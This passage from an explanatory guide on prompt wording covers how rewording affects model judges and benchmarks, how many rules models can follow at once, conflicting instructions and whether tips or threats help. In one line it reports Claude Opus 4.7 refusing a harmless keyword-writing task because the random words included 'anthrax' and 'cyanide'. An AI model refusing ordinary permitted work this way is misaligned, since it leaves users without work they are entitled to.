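For GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, Hua and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.90 under the judge. That figure covers all seven models, while the traditional scoring covered only the four open ones. For those four models, the correlation rises from 0.15 to 0.50 under the judge. The three added models are probably so far ahead of the others that no rewording changes their place.

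Rigid matching caused the instability, and a good script can avoid it without a model judge. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the traditional script simplified expressions and checked whether they were equivalent, and its rankings were as stable as the judge's (both 0.96).

Hua and colleagues read the human grades as evidence that wording hardly affects whether an answer is correct. That seems right for averages but too strong for single answers. On GPQA, 24 of the 50 questions (48%) switched between right and wrong at least once. Even on ARC-Challenge, where Gemma-2's average barely moved, 7 of the 50 switched. Gains on some questions must have offset losses on others, as with wordings A and B in the invoice table. Chance played little part, because the models always took the top-scoring token. But each question had twelve wordings and so many chances to switch, which means answers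 under any two wordings would differ less often than 48% suggests. A small model also has to guess on many GPQA questions, and a change in wording can easily change a guess.

Sadrieh's figures rest mainly on word overlap with a reference answer, which is one of the suspect methods. But in the outputs Sadrieh read by hand, the models answered in the expected form, so the switches in those outputs were probably real changes of answer.

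### When the judge's own prompt changes

Replacing a script with a model judge introduces another prompt. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the wording of that prompt matters. The study tested 33 grading tasks with five judge models and five wordings of each grading prompt, for a total of 825 conditions. Some tasks had a clear standard, such as whether an answer followed from the supplied evidence, while others were matters of taste, such as whether a reply was interesting. The judges included GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Kimi-K2.5, all run at a temperature close to zero.

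The models' Fleiss' kappa was 0.89 over five runs with the same prompt, but it fell to an average of 0.40 when the wording changed. The 0.40 is calculated from the results Subasic and colleagues list by task and model. Their text gives 0.24, which those results don't support. Rewording seems to affect people much less. In an earlier study that Subasic and colleagues cite, rewording the guidelines for human annotators lowered kappa only from 0.81 to 0.72. Ten freelancers who graded with the same reworded prompts as the models reached 0.80, but on a rescaled version of kappa, so the comparison with 0.40 is rough.

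When Subasic and colleagues reworded the prompt, kappa fell from 0.89 to 0.40. It fell about as far, to 0.39, when they kept the prompt the same and raised the temperature to 0.7. A judge's verdicts can therefore vary about as much on a single prompt at an ordinary temperature as a near-deterministic judge's verdicts vary across rewordings.

Some of the rewordings may also have changed the meaning. One prompt had "Is the response understandable?", and its paraphrase had "Is the response in the above conversation clear and easy to comprehend?" A dense legal answer can be understandable without being easy to comprehend, so a careful person might answer yes to the first and no to the second. Subasic and colleagues acknowledge that the longer version may set a higher standard. When they asked people whether pairs of prompts required the same task, the average rating was 76 out of 100. Part of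 the measured sensitivity is probably a response to small differences in meaning, which an author may not notice.

### Why both findings can hold

Hua's judge compared each response with a correct answer and chose between only two verdicts. The wording of the question has little effect on whether such a judge accepts "N₂" as a match for "nitrogen". A judge asked whether something is "interesting" has no correct answer to compare it with, so a slight change of emphasis can change the verdict in a borderline case. In Subasic and colleagues' results, kappa averaged 0.69 for whether an answer followed from the evidence and 0.26 for the overall quality of a dialogue.

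A reference answer alone doesn't make verdicts consistent. Kappa averaged only 0.47 when judges rated an answer's correctness against a reference on a scale from 1 to 5. A five-point scale has four boundaries where a verdict can change, compared with one for a yes-or-no question.

The two papers also measure different things, since Hua's main results are averages over whole benchmarks, while Subasic and colleagues' kappa compares single verdicts. When Subasic and colleagues computed averages, those were stable too. On three datasets with human ratings, the correlation between the judges' scores and the human ratings differed by at most 0.02 between the usual prompt and its best paraphrase, even though many individual scores changed.

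How much the wording matters depends on what the results are used for. If the accounts office wants to know what share of last year's invoices had errors, any of several sensible wordings will probably give a similar figure. If it uses each verdict to decide whether to pay a supplier, the wording matters for suppliers with borderline invoices.

Rankings can be unstable even when averages move little, because a small change in scores can reorder models that are close together. Subasic and colleagues had judges rank four models using five wordings of the grading prompt. They measured stability with Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical. Tau was exactly 1 on one set of everyday dialogues, but 0.18 for the correctness of answers about short texts, where one model, Qwen3.6-Plus, ranked anywhere from first to last. Oddly, the task with the clearer standard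 had the less stable ranking. Perhaps the four models were nearly equal on it, in which case a few changed scores among the 100 samples would reorder them.

### Separating wording from chance

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, accept that a model judge can remove much of a benchmark's sensitivity, and ask how much the judge itself then carries. Their design deals with the problem of chance directly. Each of 25 judges received an item with wording A, with A again, with wording B, and with B again. If J is the share of items on which two verdicts match, the cost of rewording is:

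ΔJ = J(two wordings) − J(same wording twice)

A ΔJ of −0.05 means that rewording changed five more verdicts per hundred than repetition alone. The 880 items covered four tasks, and the rewordings were modest. In the fact-checking task, one version was "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." Another replaced "factually correct" with "accurate" and slightly changed the instructions for the answer.

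Averaged over judges, the loss from rewording was 0.181 for rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, 0.057 for facts, 0.045 for choosing the better of two responses and 0.034 for choosing the more relevant of two passages. Bellibatlu and colleagues treat a loss under 0.02 as negligible. Several judges came from the same company and so weren't independent evidence. When the researchers allowed for this, only the losses for coherence and facts were clearly above 0.02.

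These losses of agreement are far smaller than the fall in kappa in *Prompt Lottery*. The measures differ, since kappa discounts chance agreement and J doesn't, and five wordings leave more room for disagreement than two. But the pattern is similar. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the five coherence ratings to "high" and "low", the loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074, so the width of the scale explained more than half of the original loss. Most of the changed ratings moved by only one point.

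The subtraction has a trap, which four of the judges show on the coherence task:

| Judge | Same wording twice | Two wordings | ΔJ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.668 | −0.332 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.998 | 0.792 | −0.206 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.902 | 0.840 | −0.062 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.670 | 0.616 | −0.054 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash changed a third of its ratings even when the prompt stayed the same. It appears to be the least sensitive of the four in the last column because rewording had little agreement left to reduce. For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues draw no conclusion about any judge that agrees with itself less than 90% of the time. Gemini 3.7 Flash is the better choice because its ratings changed little in both comparisons.

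The software around a judge also affects the results. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 inside an agent harness that sent items in batches of fifty, its agreement with itself on coherence fell from 0.998 to 0.684. ΔJ moved closer to zero, from −0.206 to −0.124, but this was not an improvement. A test of wording should run in the same setting where the finished instruction will be used.

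An earlier version of *JudgeSense*, which Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew, shows how easily such a test can go wrong. It always put the better of two candidates first, so a judge that answered "A" every time would have looked perfectly stable and perfectly accurate. One of the supposed paraphrases also reversed the meaning of yes and no, so a correct judge appeared to contradict itself. That version concluded from only three judges, all from one company, that the task matters more than the choice of judge. The new results from 25 judges don't support this conclusion, and Bellibatlu and colleagues have retracted it.

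### Are newer models less sensitive?

In *JudgeSense*, newer and larger models were not consistently more stable when the wording changed. The paper includes several models from 2026, and among the 16 judges with usable results on all four tasks, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most stable. Llama 4 Scout was the least stable, although it is newer than some of the other judges. Among three Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the largest was not consistently the most stable, and the 14-billion-parameter model did best on relevance. The set includes no OpenAI models and few of the largest models from other companies, so it can't show whether the same is true of the strongest systems.

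Subasic and colleagues argue that the problem persists in newer models, citing GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, which agreed well with each other on some grading tasks but poorly on summaries. This is weak evidence, because agreement between two models doesn't show how much either model's output changes when the wording does.

Some rewordings make no detectable difference on average. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, studied how models choose between helping a person or animal at little risk and saving an object in more immediate danger. In one case, steady rain starts to fall on a dog in its waterproof coat and on an unframed watercolour, and only one of them can go under the awning first. As a check on their results, Li and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrite the prompts and kept the 262 rewrites that two other models accepted as equivalent. This is how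 often three of the tested models chose the person or animal first:

| Model | Original | Reworded | Change, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −3.0 points (−6.3 to +0.3) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | +2.1 points (−4.8 to +9.1) |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.7% | −1.1 points (−5.6 to +3.8) |

All three intervals include both zero and changes of several points, so the test rules out a large average effect but not a modest one. Since these are again averages, choices in individual scenes may have switched in both directions.

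New content had a much larger effect in the same study. Li and colleagues took partly finished reasoning from four other models and inserted a sentence giving people or animals priority over property. The models then favoured the person or animal 19 to 38 percentage points more often than they did with a neutral sentence of the same length. This differs from rewording a user's prompt, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, an author with limited time will probably gain more by checking what an instruction contains than by polishing its phrasing.

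### Training models to ignore the wording

Developers can also try to remove the sensitivity itself, for example by training a model on many wordings of each task. Sadrieh did this with 48 datasets and tested the models on 11 tasks that were not in the training data. Shuffling all the wordings together gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models, but it did not reliably make the answers to a single item more consistent.

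One possible reason is that the wordings interfere with one another. During training, each example produces a small correction to each of the model's parameters, which are its adjustable numbers. Sadrieh computed these corrections separately for each wording on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. For 57% of the parameters, at least two wordings produced corrections in opposite directions. Averaging the corrections across wordings reduced their size by about a fifth.

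Sadrieh's remedy, Prompt-TIES, discards the smallest corrections. For each parameter, it then picks the direction with the greater total weight and averages only the corrections in that direction. On the two smallest models, this roughly halved the variation in an item's score across wordings, but it also reduced accuracy somewhat on one of them. The advantage disappeared on the two 8-billion-parameter models, possibly because Sadrieh trained those by adjusting only a small set of added parameters. Those models' scores varied much less to begin with.

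Sadrieh also examined six questions on which one model's answers had varied most. After Prompt-TIES, the model's answers to four of them no longer changed with the wording, but at least one of those answers was wrong.

Changing a question's format is a harder test for a model than changing its wording. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, turned 11,842 multiple-choice questions into true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open versions, with three paraphrases of each. A model passed a format if it answered at least two of the three paraphrases correctly. GLM4-9B passed at least one format on 76.7% of the questions, but all four on only 12.1%. Guessing often succeeds on true-or-false questions, which inflates the first figure, but the gap is too wide for guessing to explain all of it.

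Training on all four formats raised the share of questions passed in every format from 12.1% to 19.6%. Extra training on multiple-choice questions alone left it at 12.1%, so the gain came from the variety of formats, not the amount of training. Rewriting only 30% of the training questions into the other formats achieved up to three quarters of the gain. Using a larger model, GLM4-32B, raised the share even more, to 26.0% without any of this training and 31.1% with it.

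### Using several wordings at once

Most people who write instructions can't retrain the model, but they can run more than one wording and combine the results. Subasic and colleagues tried this with their five grading prompts and checked how well the combined scores correlated with human ratings:

| Dataset | Usual prompt | Best single wording | Average of five | Score that more than half agree on |
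|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

Averaging over five wordings helped more than finding the best one. The best wording differed between datasets, and none of the features that Subasic and colleagues examined, such as giving the judge a role or using a stricter answer format, reliably improved agreement.

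The correlations in the last column are higher still, but they exclude every item on which no score had a majority, which was 41% of the items on tasks with more than two possible scores. Excluding these difficult items would raise the correlation of almost any method.

Using five wordings also means calling the model five times, so part of the gain may come from repetition alone. Subasic and colleagues did not compare their method with five runs of the same wording, so we can't tell from their results how much the variety adds. An author can test this by running both methods on a sample. If repeating one wording works as well, the author doesn't need to maintain five.

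For decisions about single cases, the disagreements between wordings may be more useful than the average. If the accounts office runs all three of its wordings on the ten invoices and takes a majority vote, it gets six verdicts right, no better than wording A alone. If a person instead checks the five invoices on which the wordings disagree, nine of the ten verdicts are right. The office would still miss invoice 10, because the model gets it wrong under all three wordings.

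## How many instructions can a model follow at once?

Suppose the accounts office settles on one wording for its invoice checks and then adds a rule after every mistake: give amounts in euros, never guess an order number, flag any new bank account. After a year the list has 80 rules. If the model follows each rule 99% of the time, and missing one rule doesn't make it more likely to miss another, the chance that an answer follows all 80 is:

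P(all) = pⁿ = 0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.45

Here p is the success rate per rule and n is the number of rules. Small differences in p matter a great deal when the list is long:

| Success per rule | All 10 rules | All 40 | All 80 | All 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 13% | 2% | 0.03% |
| 99% | 90% | 67% | 45% | 20% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 96% | 92% | 85% |

Per-rule accuracy is the share of rules that a model follows, and all-rules success is the share of answers that follow every rule. Studies report one or the other, and a model can score very high on the first and very low on the second. Which measure matters depends on how serious it is to miss a rule. An answer that follows 79 of 80 rules is fine if the missed rule was about the date format, but not if it was about a new bank account, which may be a sign of fraud.

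### Does the arithmetic hold?

Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, added one to ten rules to 216 writing tasks, such as a blog post about sleep. The rules set things like the number of paragraphs or banned certain words. The researchers combined only compatible rules, and a program checked each one. In this table, the last column raises the per-rule accuracy at ten rules to the tenth power:

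| Model | Per-rule accuracy, one rule | Per-rule accuracy, ten rules | All ten followed | Expected from the arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high effort | 100% | 98% | 78% | 82% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 93% | 48% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 85% | 21% | 20% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91% | 74% | 4% | 5% |

The last two columns are close, so treating misses as independent works well here. But per-rule accuracy also falls as the list grows. GPT-4o's 94% on single rules would give 54% for ten rules, but the actual figure was 21%. Harada and colleagues also estimated success on ten rules by multiplying a separate success rate for each rule. Their estimates were off by 34 percentage points on average when the rates came from single-rule prompts, but by only 2 when they came from ten-rule prompts. An author therefore can't find out how well a long list works by testing its rules one at a time.

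The pass rate also depends on how the answers are checked. GPT-4o passed 66% of the ten-rule answers, three times as many as the checking program did.

Some of the decline comes from the task rather than the model. In a second test by Harada and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its lines of code under 80 characters 97% of the time when that was the only style rule, and 2% of the time alongside five others. One of the five required a licence notice, which contains long sentences, so the notice may have broken the limit. Kutomanov (2026) argues in *Instruction Capacity* that most counts of how many instructions a model can follow have the same flaw, because the rules all apply to one text and each new rule also makes the others harder to follow.

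Kutomanov instead uses a task in which rules can't interfere with each other. The model copies a meaningless text and replaces certain words with others, and each replacement is one rule. GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model, could handle 37 or 38 rules with 95% of its replacements correct. So per-rule accuracy falls as rules are added, even when the rules are independent. A 95% threshold still allows one error in every 20 replacements, which is too many for most offices.

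Newer models also struggle when the rules are hard. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models with up to 12 rules at a time, drawn from 36 types that ranged from including certain words to avoiding a letter throughout. A program rejected combinations that no answer could satisfy. GPT-5.5 did best, but the share of its answers that followed every rule fell below 50% at seven rules. Twelve of the 15 models fell below 50% at three rules or fewer.

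With eight rules, the models followed 41% of individual rules on average and all eight in 5.7% of answers. If they had a 41% chance of following each rule, independent of the others, they would follow all eight in less than 0.1% of answers. The actual figure is higher, probably because the average mixes very different models and a few strong ones account for most of the complete successes.

The kind of rule matters as much as the number of rules. Models wrote the required number of paragraphs 100% of the time when that was the only rule, but 40% of the time across all prompts. They avoided a forbidden word 98% and 90% of the time, respectively. Compliance tends to drop most for rules that a model must keep track of throughout an answer.

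These limits also depend on settings. Claude Opus 4.7 moved from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its output limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens. Telling models to plan first made no consistent difference. A second pass to correct the answer, or five attempts instead of one, usually let a model handle one or two more rules. The gain from five attempts was only about two fifths of what it would have been if the attempts were independent, because a model that fails a prompt once tends to fail it again.

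### From 500 keywords to 5,000

Much larger numbers come from a test with a much easier kind of rule. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, asked 20 models for a business report containing between 10 and 500 specified words. Per-rule accuracy fell in three different ways:

| Model | 100 words | 250 words | 500 words | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
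| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.4% | 84.8% | 68.9% | slow at first, then steep |
| o3, high effort | 98.2% | 97.8% | 62.8% | slow at first, then steep |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94.4% | 77.2% | 42.9% | steady |
| GPT-4o | 49.0% | 22.2% | 15.4% | steep at first, then slow |

These results are now out of date. Arize, a company that sells monitoring software for AI applications, repeated the test in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (May 2026). Three of the original models scored about the same as before, but newer models included all 500 words. Arize had to expand the vocabulary to 10,000 words to find their limits. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words at about 750 and missed nearly half of them at 2,000. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words in lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000.

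The models also failed in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 refused some requests, apparently because the random words included combinations like "anthrax" and "cyanide". Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output budget on reasoning and produced little or no report.

Arize overstates its result when it concludes that authors can now put very long, detailed instructions in a single skill file, although it acknowledges that keywords are only a proxy for other instructions. A model can work through a list of words and place each one somewhere, and nothing it writes later can undo a word already in the report, whereas a length limit applies until the last sentence. GPT-5.5 included 99% of 5,000 keywords but followed only 80% of Vasileva's rules, in prompts with at most 12. Even 99% of 5,000 leaves 50 words missing, so all-rules success would be close to zero.

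### Eighty rules and almost no perfect answers

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested lists closer to our accounts office's in length. Five models wrote a short essay under 10 to 160 rules. Five of the rules were always the same: a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, a first word, a closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words. Each figure below is the share of 160 answers that followed every rule:

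| Model | 10 rules | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

Sonnet 5's result with ten rules corresponds to following each rule about 99.4% of the time. If that rate had held with 80 rules, 60% of its answers would have been perfect, but none were.

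It is unclear how much of this collapse is due to the models and how much to rules that can't all be met together. Eliav does not report checking whether they can. At 160 rules, 155 require or ban words, and the essay must include every required word and stay within its word limit. Eliav found the same collapse when counting only the five fixed rules, but that doesn't rule out conflicting rules as a cause, because dozens of required words can make a word limit harder or even impossible to keep.

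Four answers followed every rule in an 80-rule list, three from Gemini and one from Qwen 27B, so at least some of those lists can be satisfied. No answer was perfect at 120 or 160 rules, possibly because no answer could satisfy those lists. The fall between 10 and 40 rules is better evidence of a limit in the models, though even in that range the essay gets harder to write as the list grows.

### Layout, placement and order

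Eliav also tested each list in four layouts (Markdown with headings and bullets, plain text, continuous prose and a table) and in two places (the system prompt and the user's message). No layout was best for every model. Qwen 35B did slightly better with plain text than with Markdown at most list lengths, and the gap in per-rule accuracy reached 4.8 points at 160 rules. For most models, the differences between layouts were about that size or smaller.

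Gemini 3.5 Flash was the exception. At 40 rules, its per-rule accuracy was 18 points lower with prose than with plain text. Many of the failed responses contained no essay, only what looked like part of the model's check against the rules.

Moving the list from the system prompt to the user's message changed per-rule accuracy at 160 rules in both directions:

| Model | Change |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +6.6 points |
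| Qwen 35B | +5.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | no clear difference |
| Qwen 27B | −1.8 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −8.7 points |

The advice to put rules in one place or the other therefore doesn't carry over between models. Trying both takes little effort, if the product allows it.

The order of the rules matters mainly for lists of medium length, relative to what the model can handle. Jaroslawicz and colleagues divided the error rate in the last third of each keyword list by the rate in the first third. The ratio peaked at around 150 to 200 keywords, where models missed later words more often, and moved back towards 1 on longer lists, where they missed words everywhere. Vasileva found almost no effect of order with up to 12 rules. Putting the most important rules first is a reasonable default, but some models follow later ones more often. In an experiment cited by Kutomanov, GPT-4 included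 the early words of a list more often, while Llama 3 8B included the late ones more often.

An instruction's distance from the end of the input can matter more than its order. In another study that Kutomanov describes, users gave up to six formatting requirements over a long conversation. Repeating all of them at the end of the input raised the share of requirements that models followed by an average of 22 percentage points. The models had been able to follow many of the requirements they missed, but hadn't applied them when they were scattered through earlier messages.

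### Rules that cannot both be obeyed

A list of 80 rules contains 3,160 pairs, because n rules form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Adding one more rule creates 80 new pairs that could contradict each other, and few authors reread the whole list each time they add one. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, found that growing conflict between rules helps explain why models follow a smaller share of them, even in lists of ten or fewer. They offer a tool that scores a prompt for such conflicts.

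In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) gave three models up to 20 rules drawn at random from a pool of 22, and deliberately kept rules that contradicted each other. Given a single rule, all three models followed it about 96% of the time. With 20 rules, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%.

Of the 231 possible pairs of rules, 15 were logically impossible to follow together. Nine of those involved JSON, a strict data format that doesn't allow additions such as Markdown headings or a separate summary line. In one case with eight rules, GPT-5-mini produced valid JSON, which broke the rules requiring a heading and a summary line.

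These contradictions put a ceiling on the scores. Four of the impossible pairs have no rule in common:

- valid JSON, and at least three Markdown bullets
- all lowercase, and a line beginning "Confidence:"
- the whole response inside a code block, and "Answer:" at the very start
- at most 50 words, and at least 150 words

A prompt with 20 of the 22 rules leaves out only two, so at least two of these pairs remain. An answer can therefore follow at most 18 of the 20 rules, or 90%. Sonnet 4.6 still scored 30 percentage points below that maximum, and GPT-5-mini scored 70 points below it.

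Some compatible rules also failed together. Sonnet 4.6 always followed "exactly five bullets" and "an assumptions section with at least two items" when it got either one alone, but never followed both when it got them together. It probably used bullets for the assumptions too, which made the total wrong. Adding "count the assumptions among the five bullets" could prevent this. But conflicts don't explain the whole decline, because GPT-5-mini had the fewest conflicting pairs of the three models and still declined the most.

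If the author doesn't choose between contradictory rules, the model follows its own habits. Vasileva wrote 444 impossible prompts, such as one that banned the letter "e" and required the word "telephone". All 15 models favored the same rules. They often included the required word and never avoided the letter. When a ban on digits clashed with a requirement for numbers, they usually kept the ban. An author may well want the opposite, and can set the priority with a short note such as "if these conflict, keep the word limit".

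### When the developer and the user disagree

Contradictory instructions can also come from different people. The accounts office's system prompt might require replies in English, while a supplier asks for an answer in Spanish. AI companies train models to follow an order of priority in such cases. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, ranks a developer's instructions above a user's, within limits that OpenAI sets.

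The model has learned this order, and software doesn't enforce it. The system prompt and the user's message reach the model as one sequence of tokens, with markers that show where each part came from. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites earlier research that found such rankings unreliable and found that models respond more to signs of authority or expertise in the text than to formal markers of priority. A user who claims to be the finance director may therefore have more influence over the model than the ranking allows.

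Claude Code delivers its context file, CLAUDE.md, as a user message, so a programmer shouldn't assume that a rule in the file outranks a request typed later.

A developer can avoid many of these conflicts by stating which rules a user may change:

```
Reply in English unless the user writes in another language.
Never change a supplier's bank details, whoever asks.
```

The first line turns a likely conflict into a condition. The second states the priority, though a permission setting would be more reliable.

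### Shortening a long list

Real instructions are often long enough for these problems to matter. The instructions in *AGENTIF* (2025), a test built from agent applications, averaged 1,723 words and about 12 constraints, and models rarely followed the longest instructions perfectly. *AGENTIF* recommends splitting such tasks into smaller ones with shorter instructions. An author can also include fewer constraints.

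The easiest rules to delete are the ones the model would follow anyway, since stating them can make it follow the others less reliably. Rules added after a single mistake are also good candidates, because the mistake may have been chance. The author should run the same tasks with and without a rule before deciding whether to delete it.

Merging helps when several rules repeat or overlap. Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each list once, grouping the rules, merging duplicates and adding a note wherever two conflicted. For lists of 8 to 20 rules, this raised GPT-5-mini's per-rule accuracy by 11 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 3, but made no clear difference to Sonnet 4.6 itself. Reordering the rules alone helped the two weaker models very little. These gains were measured against a random, unedited list, so a carefully written one would probably gain less. Joining three different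 requirements with "and" isn't merging, because the model can still miss any of them.

Rules that a program can check belong in code. A script can verify that the output is valid JSON, count its words or compare a total with the sum of the items, and adding more rules doesn't make it less reliable. If a check fails, the harness can send the answer back with the specific error. Rules that apply only to some tasks can go in a separate file, like the currency file in the invoice skill, so that the list is shorter for every other task.

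The accounts office might sort its 80 rules like this:

| Rules | Number | Remaining in the main list |
|---|---|---|
| Make no difference when deleted | 22 | 0 |
| Overlap, and make six separate points | 18 | 6 |
| A script can check them | 24 | 0 |
| Apply only to foreign invoices | 10 | 0 |
| Need the model's judgement every time | 6 | 6 |

If the model follows each rule 99% of the time, it would follow all 12 remaining rules in 89% of answers, compared with 45% for the original 80. On a foreign invoice, it would have 22 rules to follow and would follow them all in 80% of answers. The rule about new bank accounts should be among the 24 in the script, even if the model almost always follows it, because comparing an account number with the one on file takes only a few lines of code and a single miss could send a payment to a thief.

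## Do tips, threats and expert roles improve answers?

Now that the accounts office has cut its list to 12 rules, a colleague suggests adding a few lines to make the model try harder:

```
You are a world-class accountant with 30 years of experience.
Think step by step. This is EXTREMELY important, and I will
lose my job if you get it wrong. I'll tip you $200 for a
perfect answer. Is this invoice correct?
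```

Everything before the final question is a *prompting trick*: a phrase that adds no information about the task. Threats and polite phrases are tricks too. An instruction, by contrast, supplies something the model can use, such as a fact, a procedure, a criterion or an example. This version has one of each:

```
Our purchase orders never include freight.
Compare each item on the invoice with the attached order.
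Accept a freight charge of up to 2% of the total.
Report differences like this: "Item 3: ordered 40, billed 44."
```

A new employee could start work with the second version, but would learn nothing about checking invoices from the first.

"Think step by step" is a borderline case because it contains no information about invoices but changes what the model writes before it answers. It was also very effective for a time.

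### Why "think step by step" used to work

In 2022, a model given a maths problem often produced an answer straight away. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step", let it continue, and then used a second prompt to extract the result. They compared this with other prompts on two sets of school maths problems, using an OpenAI model called text-davinci-002:

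| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Eight examples with answers only | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Eight examples with worked solutions | 93.0% | 48.7% |

The phrase probably worked because it led the model to write out its steps. A model computes each token from the text before it, so it can use each written result in the next step. If it answers at once, it has to do the whole calculation before its first token. This fits Kojima and colleagues' finding that the phrase brought no gain on commonsense questions, or on two sets of easier maths problems that don't need several steps. The worked examples did better than the phrase, perhaps because they also showed the model what a good solution looks like.

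Developers have since trained models on large numbers of worked solutions, so newer models often write out the steps without being asked. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured how much this reduces the benefit of asking for them. (Chain-of-thought is written reasoning before an answer.) They compared step-by-step prompts with two kinds of direct answer. In one, they asked for the final answer without any working. In the other, they wrote the opening of the answer themselves and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens, which left no room for reasoning.

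The most accurate of their 36 models was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model that they ran with its built-in reasoning mode off. On competition maths problems, step-by-step prompts improved its accuracy by 16.0 percentage points over the forced answers, but by only 2.7 points over the requested ones. Although the prompt asked for no working, the model had gone past 16 tokens on 79% of the problems. Ariel and colleagues estimate the gain over requested answers like this:

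expected gain = gain over forced answers × (1 − w)

Here w is the share of requested answers that are long. For Qwen4-Max, that gives 16.0 × (1 − 0.79) = 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. So written reasoning still helps this model a lot, but asking for it adds little because the model usually produces it anyway. Even when the prompt included "Do not show any working under any circumstances", a panel of smaller open models still gave long answers about a third of the time.

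The flagship models of three leading developers now reason by default, and users can't switch this off. Telling these models to "think step by step" mostly asks for what they already do. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) raises the possibility that the instruction interferes with a model's own way of solving a problem.

A prompt's author can also discourage reasoning by accident. When Ariel and colleagues showed 29 open models five maths problems with only the final answers, the share of long answers to the next problem fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. Accuracy fell by 5.7 points compared with simply asking for the final answer. An invoice prompt whose examples say only "correct" or "incorrect" could have the same effect on a model without built-in reasoning, so its author should try adding the working to the examples.

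### Tips, politeness and pleas

Offering ChatGPT a tip became popular after an informal test in December 2023. Search Engine Journal reports that X user thebes found its answers were 6% longer than usual when the prompt offered a $20 tip, 11% longer when it offered $200, and 2% shorter when it said there would be no tip. The test measured only length, which users can ask for directly, and a longer answer can easily be worse.

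Results on politeness contradict each other. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) rewrote 50 questions in five tones and tested them on ChatGPT-4o. Very rude prompts scored 84.8% and very polite ones 80.8%, a difference equivalent to two questions out of 50. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) followed up by testing three models on 1,446 questions from six subjects, with ten runs per question. It used prefixes similar to those in the first study, such as "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?"

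This time, rude prompts generally did slightly worse than neutral or polite ones. The difference was statistically significant only in some humanities subjects, and only for GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout, not Gemini 2.0 Flash. Most of the effect disappeared when Cai and colleagues pooled the subjects. The study gives no reason to be rude to a model, though it isn't an exact replication because the earlier study used a different model.

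Emotional pleas, like threats, raise the stakes without adding information. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put sentences like "I'm absolutely terrified of making the wrong decision here" before questions from six benchmarks. On GSM8K, a DeepSeek model scored 95.0% without such a sentence and between 94.6% and 95.4% with one, depending on which of six emotions it expressed. Rewriting the question in an emotional style lowered the score by 1.5 to 6.6 points. Effects were larger on questions about social situations, but no emotion helped consistently.

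Zhao and colleagues did get modest gains from emotions by training a small program to choose one of the six for each question. They trained it on many questions with known answers. It did better than using the same emotion every time, and usually better than using none. But part of the gain may come from having six wordings to choose from. Training the program to choose among six neutral sentences would show whether the emotion matters.

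The reported benefits of other tricks have also failed to replicate. *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability* retested several phrases, including step-by-step requests, emotional appeals and telling the model to reread the question, on models ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus.

### Why a useless phrase can seem to work

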